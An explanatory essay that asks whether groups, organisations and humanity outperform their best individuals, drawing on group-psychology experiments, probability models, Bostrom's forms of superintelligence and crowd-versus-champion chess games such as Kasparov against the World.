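# Is humanity as a whole more intelligent than its best individuals?

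## What it means to compare a collective with an individual

Collective intelligence is the ability of people to solve problems by combining their work. These people may be a team of three, a company, a scientific field or all of humanity, and may combine their work through a conversation, a vote, a chain of command or a market. Psychologists have compared groups with single people since the end of the nineteenth century. Anthropologists, economists and AI researchers have since made the same comparison, and they disagree about whether groups or individuals do better.

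Adding people helps a great deal with some kinds of thinking and very little with others. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, yet Garry Kasparov, playing alone, won a chess game against a team drawn from the rest of the world.

Intelligence here means performance across tasks, so the term can apply to both a person and a company, whether or not a company has a mind. But a collective can be far ahead of an individual on one task and behind on another, and there is no agreed rule for combining these results. This problem arises in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. The essay counts organisations as intelligences, partly because economists already model them as having preferences and partly because they are good at achieving their aims. In a conversation the essay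 recounts, the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser did not count them as intelligences, because they are less versatile than humans.

### Three yardsticks

Whether a collective has done well depends on whether it is compared with its average member, its best member, or the most that the same people could achieve with perfect coordination. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, illustrate this with a hypothetical weight-pulling contest. Individuals pull 100 kg on average and groups of four pull 105 kg, so the groups do better than their average member. If the strongest of the four can pull 130 kg alone, the group does worse than its best member. Four people pulling together should manage about 400 kg, so the group achieves roughly a quarter of its potential.

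In real data, too, the result can depend on the baseline. *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which accuracy was 73.7 per cent when people worked in teams and 56.3 per cent when they worked alone. Only one of the 24 participants did better alone. The paper warns against treating this as proof that teamwork helps, since three people are more likely than one to include somebody with the right answer. If three people worked separately, each with a 56.3 per cent chance of being right, and their errors were unrelated, at least one would be right about 92 per cent of the time, well above the teams' 73.7 per cent.

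Comparing a group with whichever member happened to do best measures it against that person's luck as well as their skill. If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, for example, on average one of them will get all ten right. A fairer comparison is with someone the group could have picked out beforehand, from a rating or a track record. The best individual, in this sense, is the person who would do best at the task alone, with ordinary access to books and tools.

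### The delegation argument

In principle, a collective should never do worse than its best member, because it can find that member, hand over the task and do whatever he or she recommends. A collective that does worse must have failed to find the right person, to defer to them, or to act on their advice.

The article *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, from Arbital, an explanatory website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to create, uses the board game Go as an example. In 2010, before computer programs had overtaken the top professionals, a company the size of Microsoft could have found the strongest player on its staff and let that person choose the moves. It would then have played at a high human level, but probably not much above it, however many colleagues offered suggestions, and so it would have lost to the world champion. Delegation thus guarantees that a group can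 do at least as well as its best member, and in Go the group seems unable to do much better.

The guarantee covers only people who belong to the collective, so it did not apply when Kasparov beat a team he was not on. It applies to humanity as a whole, because the best individual at any task is by definition a member of humanity.

The right person is also easy to find in Go, because players have ratings. Nobody has a comparable rating for judging corporate strategy or foreign policy, and a confident bad judge can look much like a good one. Even when one member already has the right answer, the group may not adopt it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study in which E. Paul Torrance gave a problem to three-man US Air Force crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. When the pilot had found the correct solution before the discussion, the crew failed to adopt it in only one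 case in ten. When the gunner, the lowest in rank, had found it, the crew failed to adopt it in a third of cases. The crews were deferring to rank, which some institutions have rules to prevent. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) point out in *What Makes Us Smart?* that the most junior members gave their views first in the Canadian Supreme Court and in the Great Sanhedrin, the assembly of ancient Israel.

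A group may agree with its ablest member's advice and still not act on it, because each member leaves someone else to do the work or pay for it. The group may also have good reason not to defer, since the person who is best at a task may want something the other members do not. A group that keeps a veto for this reason gives up some performance in exchange for protection. The delegation argument therefore shows where to look for a shortfall, but not every shortfall is a mistake.

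### Process loss and types of task

The social psychologist Ivan Steiner turned the gap between what groups could do and what they do into a formula, which Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, states as follows:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

Process losses are what a group wastes through poor coordination or weak motivation. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, treated a group's result as depending on the task and on the members' resources, motivation and coordination. J. Richard Hackman and Charles Morris later added a term for process gains, to cover groups whose members try harder or think better together.

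Coordination losses are easiest to see in physical work. In research published in 1913, Max Ringelmann found that people pulling a load together each pull less as the group grows, and later experiments traced most of the loss to people not pulling at the same moment. Similarly, groups that brainstorm aloud nearly always produce fewer ideas than the same number of people writing lists in separate rooms, and the ideas are no better on average. According to Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, the main cause is that only one person can speak at a time. Motivation losses occur because people ease off when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their own share seems too small to matter, or when they suspect that others are already easing off and do not want to carry them.

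How much potential there is to lose depends on the type of task, and Steiner's classification is still the standard one.

In an additive task, the group's result is the sum of what its members do. Pulling a weight is additive, and so is listing ideas, once duplicates are removed. The group's potential rises with the number of members and always exceeds what the best member could do alone.

In a disjunctive task, such as solving a puzzle, the group must settle on one proposal. The group's potential equals the performance of its best member. A new member raises that potential only by being better than everyone already there, so on average each addition helps less than the one before.

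A conjunctive task succeeds only if every member succeeds. For example, climbers on one rope move at the speed of the slowest. The group's potential equals the performance of its weakest member, and it falls as the group grows because a larger group is more likely to include someone very weak. Climbers can reduce this effect by dividing the work, with the stronger ones going first over a difficult passage, fixing ropes and helping the others up.

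This applies well beyond mountaineering. A job that is conjunctive when organised one way can depend much less on its weakest member when organised another way, so a collective's potential depends partly on whether anyone has found a good way to split the work.

### When one success is enough

In the disjunctive case, suppose each person independently has a probability p of solving a problem. Each person fails with probability 1 − p, so all n people fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If ten people each have a 0.2 chance of solving the problem, the chance that the group has the answer is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89.

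For contrast, the table also shows a conjunctive task, where the chance that everyone succeeds is p^n. Although each member of the group is much more reliable here, with p = 0.9, the group still does worse as it grows.

| Number of people | At least one succeeds (p = 0.2) | All succeed (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

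The 0.89 figure depends on two assumptions. The first is independence, meaning that one person's failure doesn't change the chance that anyone else fails. If everyone can easily solve the same one problem in five and no one can solve the other four, each person still has p = 0.2, but ten people, or even ten million, do no better than one. Real groups fall between these two cases, because people with the same training tend to get stuck in the same places.

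The other assumption is that once one member finds the right answer, it will be obvious to the whole group, which psychologists call a eureka effect. If the right answer isn't obvious, a group of ten that picks a member's answer at random is right 20 per cent of the time, the same as a single member. It may do worse if it follows the majority, because groups often prefer a wrong answer with several supporters to a right answer with one.

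Even if both assumptions hold, adding more proposals improves the best one by less and less. If the quality of proposals is normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred about 2.5 and the best of a thousand about 3.2.

The formula comes from *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955), which used it to re-examine a well-known experiment by Marjorie Shaw. Shaw had given three puzzles to 21 individuals and to five groups of four. Three of the individuals and three of the groups solved a river-crossing puzzle about jealous husbands. If a group solves a puzzle only when at least one member could have solved it alone, the formula gives an expected success rate of 46 per cent for groups on this puzzle, against the 60 per cent that Shaw observed. For the Tower of Hanoi,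 a puzzle about moving stacked discs, it gives 33 per cent against 40. With only five groups, differences of this size are not meaningful. So those two results, which people had cited as evidence for the benefits of discussion, may show only that a group of four is more likely than one person to include someone who can solve the puzzle.

The third puzzle, about missionaries and cannibals, did not fit. No individual solved it, but three of the five groups did. Lorge and Solomon's second model offers an explanation. Suppose a puzzle has two stages, and some people can do only the first and others only the second. A group with one of each can solve the puzzle even though neither member could alone. For the puzzle about the husbands, they supposed that 15 per cent of people could do both stages, 15 per cent only the first, 15 per cent only the second, and 55 per cent neither. Groups of four should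 then succeed 61 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. They chose those percentages to fit the results, so the match does not prove the model. But the model shows how a group can beat its best member even if working together does not improve anyone's own ability.

The effect becomes very large as the number of stages increases. If a problem has five stages and everyone has a one-in-five chance at each, one person working alone solves it 0.03 per cent of the time. Ten people who work apart and compare finished answers solve it about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the ten pool their efforts at every stage, and recognise each correct step when somebody finds it, Lorge and Solomon's formula gives them a 57 per cent chance. The people's abilities are the same in all three cases. Only in the third case can they check and share partial progress, and the case for collectives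 depends heavily on that.

### Are organisations already superintelligent?

Much of the recent argument about collectives comes from people who want to know what a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans across nearly all domains, would be like. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks qualitatively better, somewhat as humans think better than other animals.

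Only the collective form can be built out of people, and it has limits that the speed form does not. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists them: the task must divide into parts that can be done in parallel, the members must spend effort on communicating, and no single member gets faster. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. According to the notes, groups do gain from members who know different things and approach problems differently, though one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

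In Arbital's account of Yudkowsky's view, a corporation is strongly superhuman only at tasks that can be divided among a great many paid people, such as designing an airliner. At other tasks, its ability ranges from below human level to that of a very good human. It has no basic advantage in speed, "since speed does not parallelize". The most contestable claim is about strategy, which Arbital treats as more like Go than like aircraft design. It says corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often worse than their own chief executive, because nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic judgements into one that is better than the best of them. This is plausible and fits the delegation argument, but the article supports it with a thought experiment about Go, the Kasparov game and general observation, not measurements. Real strategy also draws on information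 that no one person in a large firm has.

*Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), by the research group AI Impacts, lists ways in which groups could gain an advantage. Many people can do more work than one. They can specialise and teach each other what each would otherwise have to discover. They can catch one another's errors, average their estimates so that random mistakes cancel, adopt whichever claim seems most credible, or use a market to combine what they know. The page also reviews seven studies, most of which favour groups. For example, groups did better at learning mazes and at completing vocabulary tests and limericks, but not at making crossword puzzles. In a game of twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs.

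AI Impacts describes its evidence as concerning groups and individuals "of similar average intelligence", so these results show that groups outperform their average member, but not whether they outperform their best. It also leaves open whether there are tasks on which large organisations cannot do much better than one person, or have not yet even matched one. It notes, as a hint that such tasks exist, that "written by a committee" is an insult.

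Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence is all around us in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, since they "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own" (reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*). One of his examples was Kaizen, the Japanese practice of giving factory workers selected information about the wider production process so that they can improve their own step in it. He also stressed that common knowledge, in which everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it, is possible for communities but not for lone individuals.

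Weyl and Yudkowsky disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Weyl's test is whether a collective can do something that a person cannot, and almost any collective passes. Ten therapists pass because they can see ten times as many patients as one. Bostrom's definition requires performance vastly beyond that of any existing system in many general domains, so today's corporations cannot qualify, because they are existing systems themselves. AISafety.info, a website of introductory answers about AI risk, makes the same distinction. It calls corporations strong examples of collective intelligence but says they lack superhuman speed or quality, because no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded.

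### Henrich's objection

The example of the physicists raises a deeper problem, because Einstein built on earlier work. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, has argued for years that people are clever mostly because of what they learn from others. *The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2016) discusses the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia. Stuck at Cooper Creek in 1861, the explorers could not fish or hunt, and lived for a time on fish from the local people and on nardoo, a fern that the locals knew how to prepare. Burke and Wills died there, in a place where other people had lived for thousands of years. Nothing suggests that the explorers were stupid, but they had not inherited the knowledge that the locals used to survive.

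Henrich and Muthukrishna call the source of that inheritance a collective brain. It supplies thinking tools as well as facts. Written numerals, zero and fractions, for example, let schoolchildren solve problems that the ablest people in earlier societies could not have solved. They also describe laboratory experiments in which successive "generations" of participants learned to tie climbing knots or use a photo-editing program. Some participants could learn from several people in the previous generation, while others had fewer teachers. By the tenth generation, the worst performer among those with several teachers did better than the best among those with fewer. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, also argue that innovation does not depend on heroic geniuses.

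If this is right, to compare humanity with its best individual is to compare it with one of its own products. Henrich does not deny that people differ in natural ability. But when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about Einstein in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich pointed out that Einstein and a few friends had met to read books that already contained the main ideas behind special relativity, and that the patent office had put devices for synchronising distant signals on Einstein's desk. He added that Henri Poincaré reached the same equation at about the same time. Henrich thought somebody else would probably have come up with general relativity if Einstein had not.

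This weakens the claim about ten thousand physicists but doesn't quite refute it, because Einstein and Poincaré were both exceptional. But Henrich's account does make the individual's advantage look smaller. Einstein may have been a few years ahead of the field rather than the only person who could ever have made the discovery.

A narrower comparison is still possible. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* notes that knowledge can be spread over a population at one moment or built up over time. The two need different treatment because knowledge built up by earlier generations is available to both sides of the comparison. A lone expert and a team of a thousand start from the same textbooks. With that inheritance held fixed, we can ask what living people gain by combining their work instead of leaving it to the most able among them.

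The line between the two is a little blurred, because not everything people inherit is in books. Henrich and Muthukrishna emphasise tacit knowledge, which people pick up only through apprenticeship, practice and contact with experts. A lone expert with a perfect library would still lack most of it, and one lifetime is too short for many apprenticeships. Tacit knowledge is therefore an advantage for the collective, and the advantage grows with the number of trades a job needs.

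## One chess master against a crowd

Chess has a real version of the Go thought experiment. Players have ratings, the rules determine who wins, and several champions have each played a single game online against a crowd that votes on its moves. Organisers call the crowd "the World". Anyone can join, and the crowd plays the move with the most votes, even without a majority.

Four of these games had very large crowds. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat more than 58,000 voters, according to Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game. The other three games took place on the website Chess.com. Former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat 68,969 people in 2024 (Green, *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*). The world number one, Magnus Carlsen, drew against 143,000 in spring 2025 (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). That autumn Levy Rozman, a popular chess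 broadcaster, beat 225,000 (TarjeiJS, *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*). Rozman is an International Master, one title below grandmaster, and ranks far below the world elite.

| Opponent | Year | People taking part | Moves | Result for the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov | 1999 | over 58,000 | 62 | Loss |
| Viswanathan Anand | 2024 | 68,969 | 24 | Loss |
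| Magnus Carlsen | 2025 | over 143,000 | 32 | Draw |
| Levy Rozman | 2025 | 225,054 | 41 | Loss |

The largest crowd lost to the weakest opponent, so numbers alone did not help much. The headcounts are also misleading, because one vote was enough to be listed as a player, according to *Announcing GothamChess Vs. The World Starting September 30*. Rozman's opponents cast 988,000 votes over 41 moves, or about 24,000 a move, and Carlsen's opponents cast 508,000 over 32 moves, or about 16,000 a move. In both games, only about one participant in nine voted on an average move, and not necessarily the same people each time.

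### Kasparov against the World

The 1999 game ran on a 48-hour cycle. Kasparov, playing White, had 12 hours to choose a move, and four advisers then had 12 hours to study it and write recommendations. The move and the advice went online together at 3 p.m. New York time. Voting closed at 9 a.m. the next day, and the World Team's reply appeared that afternoon (Krush and Regan, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, 1999). People could vote for an adviser's move or enter their own (Microsoft, *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team*, 1999).

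All four advisers were teenagers. Étienne Bacrot of France was 16 and already a grandmaster. Florin Felecan of the United States was 19, Irina Krush, the US women's champion, was 15, and Elisabeth Pähtz of Germany was 14. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that about 5,000 people voted on a typical move and 90 to 95 per cent of them saw only the moves the advisers recommended. The rest gathered on an internet forum, where ten to twenty people became the regular analysts. A group of grandmasters in St Petersburg also published advice.

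Krush spent far more time on the forum than the other advisers did. She gathered the best ideas from it, corresponded with strong players elsewhere, and kept a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies with the arguments for and against each line. In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Michael Nielsen credits the tree with stopping people from re-examining lines already refuted and with giving everyone the same starting point for debate. It also made it easier for anyone who had found a good move to show the others why it worked.

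Krush's influence began with the World's tenth move, when Black's queen went to the square e6 (written 10...Qe6). Nobody had played the move in a recorded game. Krush had found it on an old pocket chess set, checked it with her trainers and told Pähtz, who also recommended it. It won with 53 per cent of the vote, and Kasparov later called it "a great move". Krush's recommendation then won every vote up to move 50, sometimes against all three of the other advisers. On move 18, for example, the others agreed on a knight move, but Krush backed a pawn move found by Alexander Khalifman, one of the St Petersburg grandmasters, and it won by 43 per cent to 35. On move 26 her recommendation won by less than half a percentage point.

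Nielsen concludes that the team was stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. Some commenters on his essay disagreed. One thought Krush and Khalifman had supplied nearly all the team's strength, and the thousands of voters had helped mainly by following them. Another, who had voted in the game, recalled ignoring the other advisers by about move 18 because everyone knew whose move would win the vote.

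These accounts are compatible. Many people supplied ideas, one person sifted them, and most voters approved the result. The part of the World team that played so well worked more like a research group with a good editor than like an election.

### How a drawn position became a lost one

By move 50 seven pieces were left. Each side had a king and a queen, Kasparov had one pawn and the World had two. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen, so Kasparov wanted to advance his. The World hoped to leave him no time for this by constantly attacking his king. With perfect play the game was a draw, but nobody could be sure of that in 1999, because chess programs handled such positions badly and tablebases, which are computed records of the correct result for every position with a few pieces, did not yet cover seven.

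On move 51 the voters rejected Krush's recommendation for the first time in 40 moves, and they did so again on move 52. Some participants suspected fraud. Marko and Haworth recount that one of them, Martin Sims, then showed how easy fraud was by single-handedly casting 5 per cent of the vote for a move that gave away the queen. Microsoft maintained that cheating had not affected moves 51 and 52. Later tablebases show that the World still had a draw after both moves.

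The World lost the game by playing 54...b4, which offered Kasparov a pawn. Krush and the forum had both recommended it. The other three advisers recommended moves that would have drawn, according to the modern computer analysis in The Spectator's *End of The World* (2024). Bacrot wanted 54...Qd5, bringing the queen to the centre, while Felecan and Pähtz chose 54...Qd3.

The voters had deferred to an adviser with an excellent record, much as the delegation argument recommends, and this time she was mistaken, so it would be wrong to blame the defeat on amateurs outvoting experts. The position was also very hard. Kasparov himself failed to find the winning route in his analysis immediately after the game, as Marko and Haworth note. Kenneth Regan, an International Master who had worked with the World's analysts, at first thought that 54...Qd3 lost as well. He withdrew that verdict in another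 *Kasparov Versus the World* (Regan, 2000) after a fellow player found a defence he had overlooked.

Many participants instead blamed the loss on a late email. Krush received Kasparov's 58th move later than usual, and she had school the next day, so her recommendation of 58...Qf5 missed the deadline. The voters chose 58...Qe4 by 49 per cent to 44, although the forum had already worked out that it lost. Tablebases show that 58...Qf5 would also have lost, only more slowly, though Salon's *Microsoft chess* (1999) treated this as the moment the World's game went wrong. On the next move, some angry participants stuffed the ballot for a move that gave away the queen, and Microsoft threw out the result. The World resigned three moves later.

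### Three later crowds

Anand beat the World in 24 moves in 2024. He had studied Kasparov's experience and steered the game into an unfamiliar, confusing opening. On move 14 the World took a pawn with its queen. The Spectator calls the capture superficial because Anand could reply with a queen move that began a crushing attack on the World's king. Its appeal is easy to see, since it also protected one of the World's pawns and attacked another of Anand's. The crowd had two stronger moves available and four coaches advising it.

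Before the 2025 game, *Announcing Magnus vs. the World* predicted that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win. The World nearly gave him the chance on move 5, when 35 per cent voted for 5...Bc5, a bishop move that would have lost a piece for nothing. The better move won by just 700 votes. 5...Bc5 had led the early voting until discussion among the team turned people against it, according to *Magnus Vs. The World Update*.

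After that the team became more organised. Dane Mattson, one of five coaches, told TarjeiJS that participants began listing tempting but disastrous moves in advance, and asked how Carlsen could win if they avoided collapsing. They exchanged pieces, gave him few targets and forced a draw by repeating the position three times. Carlsen said that after the opening they "didn't give me a single chance". The experts also misjudged a move. The World's 12th move demoralised its own team and at first pleased Carlsen, who later realised it was good.

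Against Rozman, the World team's discussion was good but could not persuade the majority to stop taking pieces once a few exchanges had set off what Mattson jokingly called "capturing fever." On move 16 the coaches urged a quiet queen move. The voters almost chose c5, a bad pawn advance, but settled on something safer. One move later they played c5 anyway, which let Rozman's knight settle on a strong central square.

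The coaches then rallied enough voters behind 18.h4, a creative pawn move that revived the World's chances. TarjeiJS reports that the move won by 17 votes out of thousands. Three moves later the World walked into a trap, soon had to give up its queen, and lost by checkmate on move 41.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. His jury theorem concerns an odd number of people choosing between two options, one of which is right. Each person is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than one person, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than one person, and its chance of being right falls towards zero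 as the group grows.

Three voters are enough to show the effect. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648 when p = 0.6, and 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352 when p = 0.4. With 101 voters, the majority is right with probability about 0.98 when p = 0.6 and about 0.02 when p = 0.4.

Voting therefore amplifies whatever tendency the voters already have. On many turns in a chess game the right move is fairly obvious, and a large crowd will almost always find it. But a crowd is likely to go wrong when a move looks good to most people and fails for a reason they do not see. If the typical voter looks two moves ahead and the refutation is four moves deep, adding another 100,000 typical voters only makes the mistake more certain. The pawn capture against Anand seems to have been such a mistake.

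Real chess votes differ from Condorcet's model because players usually have about 30 legal moves, not two, and the World needed only a plurality. The best move can therefore win with well under half the vote if the mistaken votes are spread over many moves. One of the World's moves against Kasparov won with 35 per cent, and moves that experts regarded as obviously bad could attract up to 10 per cent without doing any harm. But this does not help when most of the mistaken voters like the same move, as with 5...Bc5 against Carlsen. Organisers can also limit the options, as in a November 2024 game against the grandmaster Hans Niemann, when voters had only three moves to choose from. World Chess' *Historic Chess Record at Web Summit 2024* (2024) claims more than 106,000 players for that event, although Chess.com's list of record crowds omits it.

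The other difference is that the voters were not independent. If 5,000 people all copy one adviser, their majority is only as reliable as that adviser. The World in 1999 was somewhere between this extreme and Condorcet's ideal, and by move 54 it was probably closer to the extreme. Copying Krush had protected the World from many blunders that uninformed voters would have made, but it left them little protection against one of hers.

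A crowd that rarely makes a losing mistake on any one move can still be likely to make one over a whole game. If it has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding a losing mistake on each move, and these chances are independent, it will get through 40 moves without one only about 45 per cent of the time (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). The same calculation applies to a single player, but a world champion makes fewer losing mistakes.

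### Choosing moves without choosing a plan

A chess plan is a series of moves that make sense together, but a crowd that votes on one move at a time never votes on the whole series. The crowd also can't average its members' plans, as it could if they were guessing a number.

Suppose 30 per cent of voters want to advance a pawn to start an attack, and another 30 per cent want the same advance to make room for their king. The remaining 40 per cent want to exchange queens. The pawn move wins with 60 per cent. On the next turn, its supporters split evenly between attack and defence, so the queen exchange wins with 40 per cent. The crowd has now weakened its pawns for an attack it has abandoned. Every voter kept to a sensible plan, but the two moves together fit none of those plans.

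Something similar happened to the World in 1999. On move 51 it advanced a pawn that was under attack, on Pähtz's advice. On move 52 it moved its king to b2 to escort that pawn up the board, as Felecan and Pähtz advised. Krush had wanted the king on c1. Two moves later the World accepted Krush's proposal to give the pawn away so that its queen could move more freely.

The sacrifice came from Krush's analysis of the position with the king on c1, where it would have worked. Kasparov had since driven the king into the corner, where the sacrifice lost. So the crowd lost by playing a move from one plan in a position that came from another. A lone player could make the same mistake, but would not have been outvoted halfway through the first plan.

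Turnover adds to the problem. Only about a ninth of the participants voted on an average move, so the people who rejected the bad pawn advance against Rozman on move 16 may not have been the people who chose it on move 17. A crowd like this needs someone to keep track of its plan. Krush did this for the World with her analysis tree from move 10 to move 50, which was also when the World played best.

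### Other explanations for the results

The four games differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of crowd size, or even to show that voting was the deciding factor. Carlsen's opponents had a grandmaster among their five coaches. Rozman's had two coaches, both with lower titles than his, who could reach the voters only through the comments under the board. The gap in coaching may explain much of the difference between the draw and the loss.

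The effect of computer help is harder to assess. The 1999 match had no published rules of play, and both sides openly used chess programs, which were useful in the middle of the game but poor at the end. By 2025 a free program on a phone could beat any grandmaster. A rule against using one would be almost impossible to enforce on 143,000 people at home, so some of the "very, very sound chess" that Carlsen praised may have come from machines. But two of the three Chess.com crowds lost, and Anand's opponents lost quickly, so if people with programs took part, they did not control the vote.

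Carlsen's game also began from an unusual position because it used Freestyle rules, or Chess960, which shuffle the pieces on the back row, as Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* explains. This made Carlsen's memorised openings useless, but it also kept the crowd from looking up what grandmasters had played in the same position. His attention was also divided, since he was winning two Freestyle tournaments during the opening moves.

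Two strong players, Yury Dokhoian and Boris Alterman, sometimes advised Kasparov, so he was not quite a lone individual. He later admitted that he also read the World's forum during the game, where he could see which replies his opponents feared and which they had missed. The World could not see his thinking in the same way. With a private forum, it might well have drawn, and in that respect the 1999 result understates what the crowd could do.

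The slow pace helped the World. In an ordinary game Kasparov relied on preparation, memory and fast calculation. With a day or more for each move, weaker players could consult books and try variations on a real board. One of Nielsen's readers, a strong tournament player, reported struggling in email games against people rated 1,000 points lower, whom he could beat blindfolded in person.

Other crowd games do not settle the matter either. The former champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet crowd in 1996. Rensch reports in *World Champ Draws Match vs World!* that Anand, then world champion, drew with more than 5,000 voters, but he was also playing 19 other opponents. Carlsen drew with a Norwegian newspaper's readers in 2002, when he was 11, and Popular Science reports that he beat a team of Norwegians in 2014.

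None of these games compared the crowd with its own best member, which would have required that member to play the same opponent alone and at the same pace. In 1999 the World's best member was probably Khalifman, who won a version of the world championship while the game was going on. Nielsen's reader put him about 150 rating points below Kasparov. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind scores about 0.3 points a game on average, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. The World's single loss is therefore consistent with its being weaker than Khalifman, equally strong, or considerably stronger.

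Kasparov's praise for the World team is weaker evidence of the crowd's ability than it sounds, because grandmasters were helping the team. In Microsoft's mid-match press release, *Garry Kasparov Calls MSN World Challenge “One for the History Books”*, he said that the World was playing far better than anyone "rated less than a grandmaster". The same reader of Nielsen's essay said that, at one move a day, he would bet on three ordinary grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov. He would expect two to play him about level, because testing ideas on another person is so productive.

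## Small groups against their best member in the laboratory

Nobody knows how Khalifman, playing alone at one move a day, would have done against Kasparov. Psychologists can make that kind of comparison for simpler tasks by giving the same puzzle to dozens of groups and dozens of people working alone. Groups usually beat their average member, but *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) describes a general consensus among researchers that groups rarely beat their best member.

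### Cracking a code in threes

The best-known exception comes from Patrick Laughlin and colleagues at the University of Illinois, in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). They gave 760 students a code to crack, some alone and others in groups of two to five. The code randomly matches the letters A to J with the digits 0 to 9. On each trial, the solvers propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters too. The solvers then guess part of the code, such as A = 1, and learn whether they are right. They try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

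Good reasoning saves a lot of trials. If the answer to D + D is D, then D must be 0. The ten digits add up to 45, so anyone who asks for the sum of all ten letters gets back the letter for 4 followed by the letter for 5.

Laughlin's team compared each group with the best of an equal number of people working separately. The best person was whoever needed the fewest trials, so the individuals benefited from luck as well as skill. Even so, groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals, and proposed more complex equations. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three (Jarrett, 2006, *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*).

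Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found the same pattern in a smaller experiment at another university. They gave the puzzle to 30 individuals, 15 pairs and 10 groups of three, allowed ten trials, and scored a failure to solve it as eleven trials.

| Number of people | Trials needed together | Best person alone | Second best | Third best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 10.5 | – |
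| 3 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

The groups of three wasted fewer trials than pairs or individuals did. Only 20 per cent of them asked for a sum whose answer they already had in another form (after A + B = F, for example, F − B can only be A), against 53 per cent of pairs and 60 per cent of individuals. Yet their members were not better mathematicians, since only 47 per cent could solve a separate algebra problem, against 57 per cent of the people who worked alone.

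Wiley and Jensen suggest that adding a third person to a pair creates a majority and a minority, which gives people a reason to argue about the evidence. In an earlier study, Wiley had found that students in pairs often just accepted what their partner said. This explanation is plausible, but ten groups are too few to establish it. Laughlin's much larger sample is better evidence that groups of three beat the best of three individuals at this puzzle.

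### Why the right answer sometimes wins

Laughlin explains results like these by demonstrability, the degree to which someone with the right answer can show others that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for it in 1986. The group must agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic or logic. It must have enough information to reach the answer. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer, and the member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

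The letters-to-numbers puzzle meets all four conditions. A student who notices that the digits add up to 45 can convince the others in one sentence, and they will use the trick from then on. There is no such short proof for a decision like whether a company should enter the Brazilian market.

Suppose each of five people has a 30 per cent chance of finding the right answer alone, independently of the others. If one correct member is enough to convince the group, it succeeds 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7^5). If it takes two correct members, the figure falls to 47 per cent. If it takes three, as in a majority vote, it falls to 16 per cent, about half the success rate of one person working alone. The group has the same knowledge in each case, so the difference comes entirely from how easily members who have the right answer can persuade the others.

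In Laughlin's earlier work, groups did less well when answers were harder to prove. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four had to infer a general rule from examples. They matched the best of four individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only the second-best at finding the correct one. This makes sense because one counterexample is enough to refute a rule, while several rules may fit all the examples seen so far, so group members could more easily prove a rule wrong than right.

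Adding people can make a group perform worse when demonstrability is low. *The more the merrier?* reports that larger groups may be a poor choice for complex problems of this kind, even when members never meet and so cannot distract or pressure one another. Condorcet's theorem gives one reason, since majority votes become less reliable as groups grow if each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

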